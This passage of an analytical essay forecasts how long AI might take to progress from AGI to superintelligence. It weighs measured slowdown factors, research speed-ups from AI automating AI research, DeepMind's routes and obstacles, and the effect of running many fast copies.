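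Naam has data over time from inside AI companies. He estimates that models at Google complete real research tasks with 80% reliability if the tasks take a person about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes, which includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability indexes are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

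Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. A specialist who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the outside professionals METR hires, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Adjusting for this would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The slow growth is harder to explain away, but staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some improvement.

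A model that fails one in five 16-minute tasks is also still well below the experts it works for, so it still has better work to copy. Its slow progress could instead be due to a lack of written records of how experts do that work, which would fit a slowdown that starts far below the human frontier.

A better test would start at the level of the best humans and have no maximum score. METR has tried one based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024, people have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR's rough estimate is that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work.

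METR gave six AI models a near-record version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise. The newer models could therefore beat the human record, but they appear to have cost more than people would have for the same improvement.

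This measures frontier expansion but not catching up. METR could measure both by also giving the models the original 45-minute version, along with the published improvements, and recording the cost of each 1% gain up to the record. Dividing the cost of a 1% gain beyond the record by the cost of a 1% gain before it would give a slowdown factor for a fixed budget.

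## The time from AGI to superintelligence

A measured slowdown factor would not be enough to predict how long AI will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. That time also depends on how far superintelligence is above AGI, and on how much AI speeds up AI research along the way:

time = distance × slowdown factor / research speed-up

The distance from AGI to superintelligence is the number of years the improvement would take at the pace AI kept up while approaching human level. If the distance is five years and progress is four times slower beyond the human frontier, getting to superintelligence takes 20 years, or two years if AI makes research run ten times faster. The table gives the time in years for other slowdowns and research speedups, with the same five-year distance.

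| Slowdown factor | No speed-up | Research 1.8 times faster | Research 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 2 |

METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic implies a speed-up of roughly 1.8, if progress there doubled and AI's help with research explains 80% of the increase. Even with that speed-up, a fourfold slowdown would put superintelligence more than a decade after AGI.

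Nobody has measured how far superintelligence is from AGI. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from an AI safety organisation, suggests one way to picture the distance. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of an AI company's median employee to that of its few best researchers. Five more years' worth of progress would then put it beyond those researchers by two and a half times the gap between them and the median employee. The two-year figure should exclude any speed-up from help that AI was already giving, or that speed-up would be counted twice.

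The time to superintelligence also depends on how capable AGI is at the start. Google DeepMind's report puts AGI at roughly the level of the median person, so a new AGI would still have a lot of better human work to copy. If three of the five years' worth of progress lie below the human frontier, a fourfold slowdown affects only the other two. Without a speed-up, the gap is then 11 years instead of 20.

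### Could progress be faster near genius level?

A slowdown factor below 1 would mean that AI improves faster after passing the best people than it did while catching up with them. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses the example of Albert Einstein to argue for something like this. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. He had not had three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor. The essay concludes that near his level, a small change in a mind's design can greatly increase what it achieves.

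One reader objected that Einstein made so many discoveries because he was slightly ahead of everyone else. A small lead is enough to reach a discovery first, so being first is weak evidence of how intelligence relates to achievement in general. Another reader suggested that natural selection did little to make people good at abstract physics, so a small change in the brain could bring a large gain. Developers already train their models for abstract reasoning, which leaves fewer easy gains of that kind.

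The objections seem stronger than the argument. The slowdown factor depends on how much work it takes to improve a system, and Einstein's discoveries don't show how much work it would take to build a system slightly more capable than Einstein. Like Yudkowsky's comparison of brains, the essay assumes that a small difference between two people would also be a small step for AI developers.

In its essay, Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. It bases this on comparisons such as GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better on exams that people also take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Redwood expects slower progress through the range of the very best people, judging by how long AI has taken to cross that range in the past. Beyond that range, it considers steady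 gains plausible, but warns that being smarter may soon stop helping much in some fields.

### DeepMind's four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up models, data and computing power, or they could find a fundamentally new kind of algorithm. Many AGI systems could work together as a group far more capable than any member. Each generation of AI could also help build a better one. All four routes can proceed at once, but only scaling has a record that forecasters can extrapolate.

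They also list seven possible obstacles and some ways around each. The table adds a judgement of whether each obstacle would result from running out of human work to copy.

| Obstacle | Result of running out of human work? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Yes | Simulations, self-play, answers improved by longer thinking |
| Models can't form new concepts | Yes | Learning by interacting with the world |
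| No good tests of superhuman ability | Partly, as people can't supply the answers | Tests written by AI, open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Neural networks trained as they are today prove insufficient | Partly | New methods |
| Research gets harder | No | More and better AI researchers |
| Money, chips or energy run short | No | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
| Governments or companies slow AI down deliberately | No | Competition may override the slowdown |

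Several of these could therefore slow AI at about human level even if copying had little to do with its earlier speed.

The second obstacle is the *abstraction barrier*, hypothesized by Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because discovering them takes an agent that experiences the physical world and connects symbols to it. Today's models inherit concepts such as force from people and recombine them. On this view, rising benchmark scores show AI mastering concepts people have already defined, so they aren't evidence that it will surpass human reasoning at the same speed.

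Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a model that has as much training text as a modern one, but only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. That may be right, but a person with the same books could hardly have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries after Newton, along with new mathematics and observations. The example shows that forming concepts is slow and depends on earlier discoveries, but it doesn't show that computation can't form them. The small transformer that formed an internal representation of gravity is evidence that computation can, though its designers knew which law they were looking for.

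The practical side of the barrier is harder to dismiss. AI could propose a new physical law in seconds, but someone would still have to test it, and faster thinking doesn't speed up processes such as chemical reactions. Genewein and colleagues say that if superintelligence requires new concepts that must be tested this way, its progress could be limited to the speed of experimental science. They add that a barrier for individual systems might not hold back large groups of them.

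### When AI research feeds on itself

The formula treats the research speed-up as a single number, but it could rise as AI improves. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, in *Situational Awareness*, predicts that hundreds of millions of AGI systems will fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether such progress would keep accelerating.

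In one scenario, an AI can replace every remote research worker at a leading AI company, while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. But the researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Suppose every doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research AI does, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long later doublings take, depending on how quickly the work gets harder.

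| Work needed, compared with the doubling before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

Progress accelerates only if the work grows more slowly than the research effort. To estimate whether it does, Eth and Davidson compared past improvements in AI software with growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computing needed to run a program at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so progress would accelerate, as in the top row.

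Counting only researchers leaves out the chips they use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes both, and estimates that staff and chips each grew about threefold a year while algorithms became about three times as efficient. On these figures, software improves only as fast as research effort grows, which corresponds to the middle row, where progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

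Eth and Davidson discuss two further obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new model can take months. They reply that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get faster as software improves.

Another problem with fixed chips, according to Forethought, is that some new algorithms help only when developers also use more compute. Forethought says that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast without growing compute, this could plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. It considers running out of human data a smaller problem, which it expects to lengthen every step by about the same proportion without stopping progress from accelerating.

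That conclusion assumes that losing human data makes each improvement take more work but doesn't weaken the feedback. If each improvement in efficiency also adds less ability than before, it adds less to the next round of research, and progress may stop accelerating.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that a 10% gain in software efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.65 points. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, that gain has to produce at least 10% more research effort, so each point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

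"Catching Up with Human Ability and Going Beyond It" roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

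The fourfold figure comes from engineers judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The 9% figure, though, is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year coding agents took off at OpenAI. The increased use suggests that researchers find the latest models more useful, though it doesn't necessarily mean that research is going much faster.

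By the same calculation, a slowdown at human level could weaken the feedback. If a 10% gain in efficiency added only half as many points above the human frontier as below it, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 31%, instead of 15%, for progress to accelerate. A loop strong enough to accelerate before the slowdown could then be too weak afterwards. So far, the index has risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, which is evidence against such a weakening. But Cunningham and colleagues say that training compute estimates are uncertain for models since 2024, which are the closest to the frontier.

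METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. Above 1, small improvements build on one another over generations of AI, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed AI development accelerating, and development could also be fast without the number reaching 1.

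Naam's data from inside OpenAI are another reason for doubt, because they show that AI's performance on real research tasks grew slowly from June to October 2026. Together with METR's finding, they suggest that AI has sped up well-defined research work, at least at one company, but not yet all the work research requires.

Forecasters have nevertheless been moving their dates earlier. In early 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He thinks that by then an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This wouldn't mean AI could do all of a researcher's work. In the test of open-ended research by Kirgis and colleagues, agents already did all the engineering, but the papers they produced were poor.

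If AI speeds up only part of the work, progress may surge and then stall. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no compute, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such surges "growth spurts" and expect them because AI is likely to help more with some parts of training than with others.

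### Superhuman at AI research, but at what else?

Even if progress kept accelerating, it might do so only in AI research, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all kinds of work. After AGI, AI would then reach superintelligence at different times in different fields.

Forethought expects other fields to follow soon after the software intelligence explosion. It argues that AI researchers could design a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go well. A method developed on digital tasks could likewise work for most jobs. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that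 AI could do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, comes to the opposite conclusion, that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. He argues that most skills can't be learned without practice, and that AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise. Most of these data don't exist, he says, so learning more from each example wouldn't help. Simulations wouldn't help either, partly because AI researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand.

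Forethought has the better argument about matching people. Human workers learn their jobs from experience that companies could record, though companies seldom do so now and some may refuse to share the recordings. But 300 years of recordings would mostly show how people do the work. To become much better than people, AI would need to see the results of its own decisions, which can take years to appear in management or medicine. The distance and the slowdown factor could therefore be much larger for superintelligence in general than for superhuman AI research.

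### Superintelligence by number and speed

The gap could be short even if no single system became much more intelligent than the best people. Redwood Research guesses in an essay that when AI can fully automate AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. The factor of 50 is rounded down from 60, the product of working without rest (3 times), thinking faster (5 times), coordinating better (2 times) and using computing power more flexibly (2 times).

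At 50 times human speed, each of the 20,000 copies could do ten years of thinking in about ten weeks. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If the copies worked together well, they could meet that standard on problems that need only thought, with almost no improvement in any single copy. The distance in the formula would then be close to zero for such problems.

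Copies also have some advantages over human staff. They can share everything one of them has learned, and a single AI manager could talk to every worker, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But human groups benefit from their members' different skills and ways of thinking. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether copies of one model can gain as much from working together. If they all make the same mistake, adding more copies won't correct it.

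Waiting for experiments would also limit the copies. Suppose the experts spend two of their ten years waiting for results that nobody can hurry. The copies could do the other eight years of work in about two months, but they would still need more than two years in total. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect uneven progress, with much larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development. Overall, they still expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, mainly because AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's.

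Another objection is that harder problems could use up the extra labour. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that training human researchers takes years, whereas a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other uses, or within weeks by installing new ones. They therefore think rising difficulty may be only a minor obstacle.

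Their reply works better for a one-time increase in difficulty than for a continuing one. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort has had to grow about threefold each year for algorithms to become three times as efficient each year. Sustaining ten times that pace would mean tripling the effort about every five weeks. A company could do this once or twice by moving chips from serving customers to running AI researchers. After that, it would need new chips, which take time to make, or software that runs more AI researchers on the chips it already has.
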